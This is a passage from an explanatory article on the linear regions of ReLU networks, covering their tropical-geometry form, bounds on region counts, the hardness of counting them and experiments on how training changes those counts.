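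Rational weights can approximate real weights as closely as needed. Real weights can also be handled exactly by allowing any real number as an exponent. The resulting maximum is called a signomial, and it is the same as a max-affine spline. Zhang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network is a difference of signomials, but they don't use this version because signomials fall outside tropical algebraic geometry. The whole-number condition is therefore needed to use theorems from that field, but not to write a network as a difference of two convex functions.

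### Splitting the weights by sign

The layer-by-layer construction moves every negative weight to the other side of a subtraction. Suppose that each input to a layer is already a difference of two convex functions, F − G. Split the weight matrix as W = W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W and W⁻ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. The layer's preactivations are then

W·(F − G) + b = (W⁺·F + W⁻·G + b) − (W⁺·G + W⁻·F)

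Both brackets are sums of convex functions with non-negative weights, so both are convex. With P for the first bracket and Q for the second, applying ReLU gives

ReLU(P − Q) = max(P, Q) − Q

The maximum of two convex functions is convex, so the layer's output is again a difference of two convex functions, and the same step applies to the next layer.

The hidden layers of the seven-region network have no negative weights, so their denominators are all 0, and h3 is max(0, S − 1). The output weights are 1, 1 and −2. The two positive weights put S in the numerator, and the negative weight puts 2·h3 in the denominator:

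y = S − 2·max(0, S − 1)

Adding 2 to both the numerator and the denominator gives a tidier form:

y = [max(0, x1, x2, x1 + x2) + 2] − 2·max(1, x1, x2, x1 + x2)

The second maximum omits the 0 in S because 0 is less than the 1 already there. A negative weight in a hidden layer produces a denominator sooner. For example, the unit ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) has P = 1 and Q = S, so its output is max(1, S) − S.

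### Overlaying the two partitions

The numerator of y divides the plane into the four quadrants. The denominator also has four regions. Its constant term is largest where S is at most 1, and the other three terms are largest in the three regions where h3 is on. The output y is affine wherever neither polynomial changes its largest term, so its regions come from laying one partition over the other. The quadrants cut the region of the constant term into four pieces and leave the other three regions whole, which makes seven:

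| h1, h2, h3 | Numerator | Denominator | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| on, off, off | x1 + 2 | 2 | x1 |
| on, off, on | x1 + 2 | 2·x1 | 2 − x1 |
| off, on, off | x2 + 2 | 2 | x2 |
| off, on, on | x2 + 2 | 2·x2 | 2 − x2 |
| on, on, off | x1 + x2 + 2 | 2 | x1 + x2 |
| on, on, on | x1 + x2 + 2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 | 2 − x1 − x2 |

The numerator and denominator have four terms each, which makes sixteen possible pairs, but nine of them never occur. For example, x1 would have to be both at most 0 and at least 1 for the numerator to be 2 and the denominator to be 2·x1.

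Neighbouring pieces of an overlay can also share an affine map, and they then form a single linear region. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (Lezeau, Walker et al., 2024) gives the example S − max(0, x1). The overlay consists of four quadrants, but the tropical factor 0 ⊕ x1 cancels, leaving max(0, x2), which has two linear regions.

### Newton polytopes

The Newton polytope of a tropical polynomial is the smallest convex polytope that contains all its exponent vectors. The exponent vectors of S are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so its Newton polytope is the unit square. Each term's exponent vector is also its slope, so the square's corners are the same four points as the centres in the first layer's power diagram.

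Each corner of the square corresponds to one region of S. At an input x, the term with exponent vector a has the value a·x, so the largest term is the one whose vector extends furthest in the direction of x. For x = (2, −1), the corners have the values 0, 2, −1 and 1, in the order above, so the largest term comes from (1, 0) and S equals x1 at this input. The largest term changes when x is perpendicular to a side of the square, so each side corresponds to a perpendicular border between two regions.

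When the terms have different constants, one plots each constant as a height above its exponent vector and takes the convex hull of the raised points. The regions correspond to the vertices on the upper surface of the hull. For max(1, S), the corner (0, 0) has height 1 and the others have height 0. Seen from above, the hull has a crease along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with a triangle on either side. The crease corresponds to the diagonal piece of the border of h3, and the triangles to the two points where that border bends.

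If a term's raised point isn't a vertex of the upper surface, the term is redundant, meaning that removing it doesn't change the function. In max(0, x, 2x), the exponent 1 lies halfway between 0 and 2 at the same height, so the term x is redundant. Lezeau and colleagues prove that a tropical polynomial with no redundant terms has exactly as many terms as linear regions.

### Zonotopes

A single ReLU unit with weight vector w has two exponent vectors, 0 and w, so its Newton polytope is the line segment between them. Adding two tropical polynomials gives the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, which is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. A Minkowski sum of line segments is called a zonotope. For example, the unit square is the sum of a horizontal segment from h1 and a vertical one from h2.

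Zonotopes also show why some activation patterns are impossible. Adding a third unit ReLU(x1 + x2) to S adds a diagonal segment to the square and turns it into a hexagon. The three units have eight conceivable patterns, but the hexagon has only six corners. The other two patterns are (on, on, off) and (off, off, on). Both have the exponent vector (1, 1), which lies inside the hexagon, so neither occurs on any region.

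If the third unit has a bias of −1, the point for the pattern on, on, off stays at height 0, while the hull of the other raised points reaches a height of only −1/3 at (1, 1). The pattern's point therefore becomes an upper vertex, and the pattern gains a region, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In general, exponent vectors in the interior of the Newton polytope belong to bounded regions.

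In deeper networks, the step max(P, Q) takes the convex hull of the union of two polytopes, and the next layer adds the results. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe zonotopes as the building blocks of the construction. They also recovered a known upper bound on the number of regions by counting vertices.

### Decision boundaries

A classifier with two outputs, f1 and f2, chooses the class with the larger one, so its decision boundary is the set of inputs where f1 = f2. If f1 = P1 − Q1 and f2 = P2 − Q2, this condition becomes

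P1 + Q2 = P2 + Q1

Both sides are now tropical polynomials. On the boundary, a term from the left side ties with a term from the right side for the largest value in max(P1 + Q2, P2 + Q1). A polynomial's tropical hypersurface is the set of points where two or more of its terms tie for largest, so the decision boundary is part of the hypersurface of this maximum. On the rest of the hypersurface, only terms from the same side tie, and the classifier's formula changes but its decision doesn't. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024) point out in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* that mathematicians had already studied the part that forms the boundary, in a field that keeps track of the signs of terms.

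*On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) derives the polytope of this combined polynomial for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The polytope is the convex hull of two zonotopes, one for each class. Each hidden unit adds a segment along its weight vector to the zonotope for class 1. The segment's length depends on how strongly the unit's output weights favour class 1, through a positive weight to f1 or a negative weight to f2. The zonotope for class 2 is built the same way, with f1 and f2 swapped.

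For example, f1 = |x1| and f2 = |x2| are each the sum of two ReLU units. Apart from a common shift, the zonotope of f1 is the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the zonotope of f2 is the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). Their convex hull is a diamond. The decision boundary, where f1 = f2, consists of the two diagonals of the plane. These diagonals form four rays from the origin, each perpendicular to a different side of the diamond.

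The result needs an extra condition, because the two outputs may be equal throughout a region. In a network without biases, for example, both are 0 wherever every hidden unit is off. Such a region belongs to the set where f1 = f2 but not to the hypersurface. Zhang and colleagues' version, which deals with a single output and a threshold, includes a condition that excludes this case.

Alfarra and colleagues used the polytope to prune networks, which means removing weights while trying to preserve accuracy. Their method looks for a sparser network whose polytope is close to the original network's. In the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16, it removed 90% of the weights it was applied to, with a marginal loss of accuracy. The polytope is therefore a usable guide for pruning, but the theorem covers only one hidden layer, so it can't describe the decision boundary of either classifier as a whole.

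### Computing the tropical form

Lezeau and colleagues' software library, TropicalNN.jl, converts a network into a numerator and a denominator, removes redundant terms from each and lists the exact linear regions. To find the regions, it overlays the partitions defined by the numerator and denominator, discards intersections without full dimension, and merges neighbouring pieces with the same affine map. With s terms in the numerator and t in the denominator, this takes up to (s·t)² checks on polytopes, or 256 for the seven-region network. A second algorithm works through the layers in order without writing out the full expression.

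Listing the regions is practical only for small networks. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 60 units, the library found about 1,800 regions on average and took tens of seconds. The largest networks trained on images of handwritten digits had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of only 8 units each. These had more than 10,000 regions on average, and listing them took on the order of 1,000 seconds. Better software could raise these limits, but even deciding whether a deep ReLU network has more than a given number of regions is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every network.

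The library can also compute a box around the origin that is guaranteed to touch every linear region. For the seven-region network, a box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate is large enough. Such a box is useful for other counting methods, because many of them search only a bounded part of the input space and could otherwise miss regions outside it.

One can avoid the full list by looking only at terms that matter for actual data. In *TropEx*, Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021) developed an algorithm that uses a data set to extract linear terms from a network, and they studied the coefficients of those terms. They found significant differences in how convolutional and fully connected networks use linear regions to generalise. The coefficients determine what the network does with an input, so this approach is more relevant to interpretability than counting regions.

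### What interpretability gains

An exact algebraic form can be used to prove that two networks compute the same function. The networks f − g and p − q are equal exactly when f + q = p + g. Both sides are maxima of affine functions, and each has a unique form once redundant terms are removed, so it is enough to compare the remaining terms. For example, ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) equals x1 because max(0, x1) = x1 + max(0, −x1).

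The tropical form can also be used to prove general theorems about training. Brandenburg and colleagues studied the parameters of classifiers that are differences of two convex piecewise linear functions. For a linear classifier, any two parameter settings that make at most k errors are connected by a path that never exceeds k errors. They proved that this can fail for piecewise linear classifiers, so a gradual path from one good solution to another may have to pass through worse ones.

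The number of terms is a serious obstacle to explaining a particular network. If 50 hidden units with two inputs all have an output weight of 1, multiplying out their sum gives 2^50 terms, one for each conceivable activation pattern. At most 1,276 of these are not redundant, but a program that expands the product before removing redundant terms has to create them all. Lezeau and colleagues found many redundant terms throughout training in a network with ten hidden units. When they compared networks with equal numbers of units, the deeper ones had more terms left after the redundant ones were removed.

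The terms that remain are hard to interpret individually. At the input (2, −1), the numerator of y is x1 + 2, which increases with x1, while y decreases. Only the difference between the numerator and the denominator describes the network's behaviour, and many pairs have the same difference. Adding max(0, x1 − 5) to both polynomials would leave y unchanged, but each would have six terms instead of four and a new border at x1 = 5, where no unit switches. Removing redundant terms from each polynomial separately would not undo this, and Lezeau and colleagues leave the search for the simplest pair to future work.

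*On polytopes*, a LessWrong post, makes a broader objection and calls the use of tropical geometry in machine learning a "type mismatch". Algebraic geometry deals with exact quantities such as the degree of a polynomial, while a trained network only approximates its target function, and the exact arrangement of its pieces is partly random. For example, changing max(0, x, 2x) to max(0, x + 0.01, 2x) turns a redundant term into one with its own region. A count of terms gives this region the same weight as any other, even though the change alters the function by at most 0.01.

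In the comments on the post, defenders of the tropical approach reply that ReLU networks are piecewise linear and that tropical geometers have studied such functions closely. They also argue that convex functions are much easier to analyse, so splitting a network into two convex functions could help even though the split isn't unique. The post's author asks for a concrete prediction or idea that tropical geometry contributes. The pruning method of Alfarra and colleagues is a practical application, but it compares whole polytopes and doesn't require any single term to be meaningful.

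## How many regions a network can have

A network's architecture sets the maximum number of regions it can have, and its weights determine how many it actually has. For a single layer of ReLU units, the maximum follows from a classical result about hyperplanes.

### One layer

A new line in the plane splits every region it passes through. If it crosses k other lines at different points, it passes through k + 1 regions and so adds k + 1 regions. Starting from the undivided plane, three lines add 1, 2 and 3 regions, for a total of 7. The same argument works in n dimensions. The existing hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. With m hyperplanes, the maximum is

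C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of m. For three lines, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The seven-region network reaches the same number in a different way, since one of its three borders is bent.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) credits the formula to Zaslavsky (1975). Hyperplanes create the maximum number of regions exactly when they are in general position. For lines, this means that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. Three parallel lines make only 4 regions, and three lines through the same point make 6.

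A layer of m units can produce all 2^m activation patterns if it has at least m inputs. With fewer inputs, some patterns are impossible, but the number left can still be enormous. Consider a ReLU layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 units, the size of the MLP layers in the smallest GPT-2 model (which uses GELU instead). The formula gives about 2^2487 regions, a number with 749 digits. This is a tiny fraction of the 2^3072 possible combinations of active and inactive units, but still far too many to list. A computer listing a billion billion regions per second since the Big Bang would have listed fewer than 10^36 by now.

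### Folding

Extra layers can multiply the number of regions by folding the input space. Take a layer of two units whose outputs combine into

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

Between 0 and 1, the graph of this function is a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The function folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length, so each half covers the whole interval. The next layer's graph between 0 and 1 therefore appears twice, once in each half, with the second copy mirrored. Applying t twice gives two tents with four linear pieces in total, and applying it L times gives 2^L pieces.

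A ReLU network with ten layers of two units each can divide a line into 1,024 linear pieces. A single layer with the same 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces, and matching the deep network would take 1,023 units in one layer.

The ridge in the seven-region network is also a fold. The inputs (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) lie on opposite sides of it and both give y = 0.8, so a later layer that receives only y computes the same output for both. Another unit, ReLU(y − 1/2), would switch in two places, where h1 + h2 is 1/2 and where it is 3/2.

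Montúfar and colleagues used folding to prove a lower bound for networks with any number of inputs. They divide the units of each layer evenly among the n0 inputs. If each input gets p units, these can fold its coordinate p times, so the layer places p^n0 cubes on top of one another. The last hidden layer cuts the resulting cube with hyperplanes in general position, and every cut reappears in all the copies. With L hidden layers of n1, …, nL units, each at least as wide as the input, the maximum number of regions is at least

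⌊n1/n0⌋^n0 · … · ⌊n(L−1)/n0⌋^n0 · [C(nL, 0) + … + C(nL, n0)]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The earlier construction by Pascanu and colleagues multiplied the count by only about n/n0 per layer, without the exponent n0.

*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) gives the bound's growth as (n/n0)^((L−1)·n0) · n^n0 for a fixed number of inputs n0 and L layers of width n. This is exponential in depth, whereas the maximum for a single layer with the same L·n units grows only like (L·n)^n0. Comparing networks with equal numbers of units somewhat favours the deep one, which has about L·n² parameters against L·n for the shallow one, but Montúfar and colleagues show that the advantage remains exponential when they count regions per parameter. A layer with fewer than twice as many units as the network has inputs contributes a factor of 1, so the bound includes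 no increase from folding in that layer.

### Upper bounds

The simplest upper bound for N hidden units is 2^N, the number of conceivable activation patterns. Montúfar (2017) improved it by applying the hyperplane formula to each layer and multiplying the results. The dimension in each layer's formula is the smallest width so far, counting the input, because a signal that has passed through a narrow layer can't vary in more dimensions than that layer has units.

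Serra and colleagues (2018) noticed that switched-off units narrow a layer in the same way. The seven-region network, for example, has two inputs, a first layer of two units and a second layer of three, counting the copies of h1 and h2. Multiplying the two layers' maxima gives a bound of 4 · 7 = 28 regions. But the second layer can make seven regions only in the quadrant where both first-layer units are on. In each of the two quadrants where only one is on, the second layer's inputs lie on a line, which three units can cut into at most four parts. Where both are off, its inputs are constant, so it can't divide that quadrant. The bound is therefore 7 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 16.

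*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound on the number of regions, for any number of layers, as a sum of products C(n1, j1) · … · C(nL, jL). Each j can be read as the number of off units in a layer. It can't exceed the number of inputs, the width of its layer, or the number of units still on in any earlier layer. The bound assumes that regions have as few off units as possible, which is the case that allows the highest count.

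The table compares the bounds for networks with two inputs.

| Hidden layers | Lower bound on the maximum | Serra et al. | Montúfar (2017) | 2^N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 7 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 35,000 | 175,616 | 175,616 | about 1.07 billion |
| 30 | 466 | 466 | 466 | about 1.07 billion |

The bound of 16 is exact for the smallest architecture. A network reaches it if its second-layer units switch along 3h1 + h2 = 3, h1 + h2 = 2 and h1 + 3h2 = 3, because these lines all cross each other where h1 and h2 are positive, and each line crosses the positive half of both axes. The seven-region network has the same architecture but fewer than half as many activation regions.

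The bound of Serra and colleagues brings no improvement for the network with three layers of 10, because switching off two units still leaves eight on, more than the two input dimensions. The bound helps more when a layer is narrow. It allows at most 672 regions for layers of 10, 1 and 10 units, but 6,272 if the narrow layer comes last.

### Counting the regions of a given network

Testing whether one activation pattern occurs is easy, because the pattern turns each unit's condition into a linear inequality, and a linear program can determine whether any input satisfies them all. The difficulty is the number of patterns, so exact algorithms try to avoid testing most of them.

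One approach is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable z that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose that x1 and x2 lie between −2 and 2 in the seven-region network. The preactivation of h3, p = h1 + h2 − 1, then lies between −1 and 3, and four inequalities describe the unit:

h3 ≥ 0, h3 ≥ p, h3 ≤ p + (1 − z), h3 ≤ 3z

The constraints force h3 to equal p when z = 1, and force h3 to be 0 and p to be at most 0 when z = 0. A solver can search for all combinations of zeros and ones that some input satisfies, discarding whole groups at once. Serra and colleagues counted regions in this way. The method needs a bounded input domain, because the numbers −1 and 3 come from limits on the inputs.

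These limits can become exponentially looser with depth, which makes the solver's search less efficient. Plate and colleagues report that even the best solvers can optimise over only fairly small networks with at most a few hidden layers. Their method changes a trained network to have fewer regions in the domain of interest. In a chemical engineering problem containing three networks, this reduced computing time by 40 to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference.

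Other algorithms start in one region and walk to its neighbours. For each unit, a linear program checks whether the unit's border forms a side of the current region. If it does, switching that unit's state gives the pattern on the other side. In the seven-region network, switching h1, h2 or h3 leads from the triangle to its three neighbours, which lead to the remaining three regions. The algorithm never tests the impossible pattern off, off, on as a separate candidate. By Gaines and Bi's result on neighbours, a region has at most 2d sides on average for d inputs, so the work depends mainly on the number of regions. Exact listing has so far been practical for thousands of regions, as in the experiments of Lezeau and colleagues.

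For larger networks, researchers can count only the regions that meet a chosen plane in the input space, such as the plane through three data points. Every input on the plane has the form p + s·u + t·v, where p is a point and u and v are directions, so the first layer effectively has two inputs, s and t. For the layer of 3,072 units, this reduces the upper bound from about 2^2487 regions to 4,720,129. On a line, the bound is 3,073. SplineCam, a tool by Humayun and colleagues (2023), draws the exact regions in a bounded part of such a plane. The plane misses almost all of the network's regions, but it can show those around chosen inputs.

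Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, list regions with a tree search. Their algorithm sets units on or off layer by layer and abandons a branch when no input satisfies its inequalities. With skip connections, a layer's input also includes the outputs of some earlier layers. Once the earlier units' states are fixed, these outputs are all affine functions of x, so the same search works with an extra term in each inequality. Joyce and Verschelde also store each region's affine map, which speeds up later predictions there.

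A skip connection that carries the input itself past a layer, as the residual stream does in a transformer, also affects the upper bounds. Switching off units in that layer no longer removes dimensions from what the next layer receives, so the argument that lowered the bound from 28 to 16 fails.

### How hard counting is

Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. This means that counting them is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

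Counting regions can be hard even for very simple networks. One such network is built from a graph, with an input for each vertex and a unit ReLU(xi − xj) for each edge between vertices i and j. An activation pattern gives each edge a direction, from the larger input to the smaller. The directions can't form a loop, because an input would then have to be larger than itself. For a triangle, six of the eight ways to direct the edges are possible, so the network has six regions. For a general graph, counting the loop-free ways to direct the edges is #P-complete. The formula gives the number of regions immediately when a layer's hyperplanes are in general position, but in this construction they all pass through the origin.

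With two hidden layers, even deciding whether the output has more than one linear region is NP-complete. The proof translates a logical formula into a network that outputs

max(0, T(x) + ε − penalties)

The function T is 0 at points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and negative everywhere else. Each clause of the formula adds a penalty. Where all coordinates are 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For (not x1) and (x1 or x2), the penalties are ReLU(x1) and ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (0, 1), which makes the formula true, both penalties are 0 and the output is the small positive number ε. The output has a small bump at every assignment that makes the formula true and is 0 elsewhere. If no assignment makes the formula true, the output is 0 everywhere and the network has one linear region.

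The same question is trivial for activation regions, since one first-layer unit with a nonzero weight creates two regions. The table shows how the results depend on the definition. The counts never increase from one row to the next.

| Definition | What counts as a region | More than one region, with two hidden layers? | Exact counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | Inputs with one pattern | Easy | Polynomial space |
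| Proper activation region | The same, with full dimension | Easy | Polynomial space |
| Convex region | A piece in the smallest division into convex pieces | NP-complete | No finite algorithm known |
| Open connected region | A largest connected open set with one affine map | NP-complete | Exponential time |
| Closed connected region | The same for closed sets with full dimension | NP-complete | Finite algorithm known |
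| Affine region | All inputs with one affine map, connected or not | NP-complete | Polynomial space |

For example, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) is 0 on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These quadrants are two regions under the first four definitions, for a total of six, but a single region under the last two, for a total of five.

Polynomial space means the memory needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network, though the time may still be exponential. For activation regions, a program can test all patterns one at a time and store only a running total. For affine regions, it would also have to store which maps it had already counted. Stargalla and colleagues avoid this by going through every affine map whose coefficients are small enough to occur and checking whether the network uses it.

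Approximate counting is also hard. For networks with three or more hidden layers, under the four definitions based on the function, guaranteeing an estimate within a factor smaller than 2^n + 1 is NP-hard, where n is the number of inputs. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that has at least 2^n + 1 regions if the formula can be true and a single region otherwise, so a better estimate would show whether the formula can be true. Whether good estimates are possible for one hidden layer is an open question. Deciding whether two networks with at least two hidden layers compute the same function is also intractable in general (coNP-complete), so the tropical test for equality can't be efficient for every pair of networks.

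One of Stargalla and colleagues' results relies on an assumption that has since been refuted. They ruled out algorithms that run in 2^o(n) time, which grows more slowly than any fixed exponential, by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis states that no such algorithm exists for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results don't rely on the hypothesis and still stand. The refutation also doesn't make counting faster in practice. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

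### What the maximum leaves out

For one layer, the maximum number of regions is no guide to whether a network has been trained. Randomly drawn hyperplanes are in general position with probability 1, so almost every setting of the weights reaches the maximum. Training can move the borders towards the data or away from it without changing the number of regions.

In deep networks, the number of regions depends on the weights, and the highest counts require very particular ones. Halving the output weights of every tent layer lowers the peak from 1 to 1/2. The next layer's second unit then never turns on, so the network has only two pieces between 0 and 1 at any depth. Ten identical layers keep all 1,024 pieces only if the peak falls short of 1 by at most about 0.002. Montúfar and colleagues point out that sufficiently small changes to the weights preserve the regions, so random weights have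 a positive probability of reaching any achievable count, though this probability may be very small.

A high count also doesn't mean that a network has learned that many separate things. All 1,024 pieces of the folded tent have a slope of 1,024 or −1,024, and they repeat one pattern. A layer's regions share its weights and biases, and the layer with up to 2^2487 regions has only about 2.4 million of these parameters. Even a training set of 10^13 inputs would reach at most 10^13 of that layer's regions, and the rest would contain no training data.

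Plate and colleagues note that trained networks typically have fewer regions than the upper bounds allow. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes in its survey of earlier work that many researchers worked on tightening those bounds, while Hanin and Rolnick studied the average number of regions over random weights.

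## How many regions trained networks have

Training starts from random weights, so the average number of regions over random weights is a better guide to trained networks than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound on this average that doesn't grow exponentially with depth. In experiments on small networks, training usually changed the number of regions by only a small factor, but it can move their boundaries a long way.

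### The average over random weights

Suppose a network has n inputs and a total of N hidden units, with N at least n. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem concerns the activation regions inside a cube in the input space, provided the cube isn't too small. Their average number, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(T·N)^n / n!

where T is a constant that depends on the distribution of the weights and biases. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula. A single layer with many more units than inputs has about N^n / n! regions, so as long as T is moderate, a typical deep network has about as many regions as a shallow one with the same number of units.

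The theorem assumes that the weights and biases have continuous distributions and that no two units share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. Two further assumptions determine T. One limits how steeply a unit's preactivation changes with the input, on average over the random weights. The other limits how concentrated a bias's distribution can be around any value, given all the other parameters.

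The typical number of regions can still be enormous. For a network with 768 inputs and twelve layers of 3,072 units, N^n / n! is about 2^5,391, though this is far below the worst-case upper bound of about 2^29,800. If a network has fewer units than inputs, the theorem gives only the simplest upper bound, 2^N.

### Why depth doesn't multiply the regions

With one input, a new region begins wherever a unit switches. Let z(x) be a unit's weighted sum before the bias b is added. The unit switches where z(x) = −b. Over a short step dx, z changes by about |z′(x)|·dx, and the unit switches only if −b lies between the values of z at the start and end of the step. If |z′(x)| is at most G and the probability density of b is at most B, the unit switches during the step with probability at most G·B·dx. On average, one unit switches at most G·B times per unit of length, and N units create at most N·G·B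 new regions per unit of length. With n inputs, regions have corners where n boundaries meet, and there are about N^n / n! ways to choose n units out of N.

A unit can switch many times only if its preactivation repeatedly crosses zero. The tent network does this with very steep slopes. After nine tent layers, the signal has a slope of 512 or −512 everywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit in the next layer with its threshold at 1/2 switches 512 times. With gentler slopes, the signal would oscillate over a much smaller range, and the bias would have to place the threshold within that range. Random weights are unlikely to produce either arrangement in layer after layer. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) illustrates this with a similar sawtooth function, which lost most of its teeth when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the weights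 and biases.

Hanin and Rolnick also give an informal argument for why later layers add no more regions per unit than earlier ones. Under a standard random initialization, the slopes of the preactivations have about the same typical size in every layer, so a unit in the tenth layer should create about as many new regions as a unit in the first.

The theorem also applies to trained networks, whose weights are random because their starting weights are, if the trained weights meet its assumptions. However, training is not guaranteed to keep the slopes moderate or the biases spread out. If training made T large, the bound would allow many more regions. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

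### Counts on images of digits

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They first counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the number of regions along a line was very close to the number of hidden units. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks reached 95 to 98% accuracy on test images without a large increase in regions.

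Hanin and Rolnick then counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The predicted number is N²/2, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. The counts started close to the prediction and again dipped slightly before recovering. A lower bound from Montúfar and colleagues implies that the same architecture could have at least 2.1 million regions on a plane.

These results cover only lines and planes, which contain almost none of the 784-dimensional input space. A network with 60 units has fewer units than inputs, so the theorem allows all 2^60 patterns in the full space. The experiments still show that a trained network doesn't repeatedly fold the input space along the directions between images, where folding would be most useful for telling the images apart.

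Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary, which requires no slice. For 10,000 random points with the same average and spread as the MNIST images, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. It grew and then shrank, while the number of regions fell and then rose. They suggest that a network may first learn general patterns, which need few regions, and then fit individual examples, which need more, but they call this speculative.

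### Memorising random labels

A network that learns a simple task may have few regions because the task requires no more. To test this, Hanin and Rolnick replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. A network with three layers of 32 units had slightly more regions along a line when it memorised more labels, but the number stayed within a small factor of its starting value of about 96. They also trained networks of this size on random points in the plane with random labels. These started with about 4,600 regions, and the number rose further when there was more to memorise, except on the hardest task, where training failed.

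*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the task becomes too hard. It used the same architecture, with random labels for points in a square, and counted every region that met the square. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training points | Before training | After 1,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
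| 500 | 1,151 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 44 | 41 |

Qi and colleagues call the fall in the last two rows expressivity saturation, and describe it as a network using fewer regions as its task becomes more complex. A simpler description is that training failed. The network has only about 2,300 weights and biases, far too few to memorise 10,000 random labels, and it formed no useful boundary between the classes. A network that can't fit random labels can do little better than predict equal odds everywhere, which takes only one linear region. The size of the fall also depends on the training algorithm. With 5,000 points, 452 regions remained after 10,000 epochs with Adam, a widely used optimiser, and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent.

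The number of regions fell less with three inputs. After 100 epochs, the count in a cube had dropped from about 12,700 to 12,200 with 10,000 training points and to 6,200 with 100,000. These runs were much shorter than those in the plane, where the counts often fell at first and recovered later. Exact counting is too slow for networks with many more inputs, and random labels have none of the structure of real data, so it is unclear whether the same collapse occurs in practical networks.

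Qi and colleagues also tested how many units a network needs to learn a function with a known number of linear pieces. Three layers of four units can exactly represent any continuous function with four pieces on an interval. In their experiments, however, networks with three equal layers needed 108 units in total before training brought the largest error below 0.02 in at least two of three runs. For functions with 24 or 32 pieces, no network succeeded, even with 192 units. These results depend on the training procedure and the strict error limit, but they show that a network may be unable to learn many of the functions it can represent.

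### Boundaries move away from the data

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measured what they call local complexity, the density of boundaries near a data point. Like Fahradyan and colleagues, they counted the units that are on at some corners of a small neighbourhood and off at others. Each neighbourhood had 50 corners, placed a small step forwards and backwards from the data point along each of 25 random, mutually perpendicular directions.

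The method becomes less accurate in later layers, because the network distorts the neighbourhood and the corners no longer describe its shape well. Humayun and colleagues found little distortion in a convolutional network when the steps were small enough.

In one experiment, a network with four layers of 200 units was trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Local complexity near the data fell, rose while the network was fitting the training images, then fell again from about step 10,000. Around the same time, the network began to resist adversarial attacks, long after it had learned to classify ordinary images. This delayed robustness is a form of grokking, in which a network improves well after it has fitted its training data.

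Humayun and colleagues drew the exact regions on a plane through three training images to see where the boundaries had moved. Late in training, many boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the images. Local complexity also fell near random points, so the boundaries had not spread out evenly. The change is clear on this plane, but one plane can't show how much of the input space it affects.

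These findings are compatible with the nearly constant counts on MNIST, because Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along whole lines and planes, where boundaries can move without changing the total. Their experiments may also have been too short. If they trained on all 60,000 images, their 20 epochs were about 9,400 training steps, and they would have stopped just before the final fall that Humayun and colleagues observed.

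Humayun and colleagues argue that the movement of the boundaries causes grokking. Their evidence is mainly that the two occur together in several kinds of network, and they have no theory of why the boundaries move so late. The change came sooner in larger networks and later in networks that had to memorise more random labels. Batch normalization, which tends to keep boundaries close to the data, prevented or greatly delayed the gain in robustness, so the "always" in the paper's title is too strong.

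### A formula for local complexity

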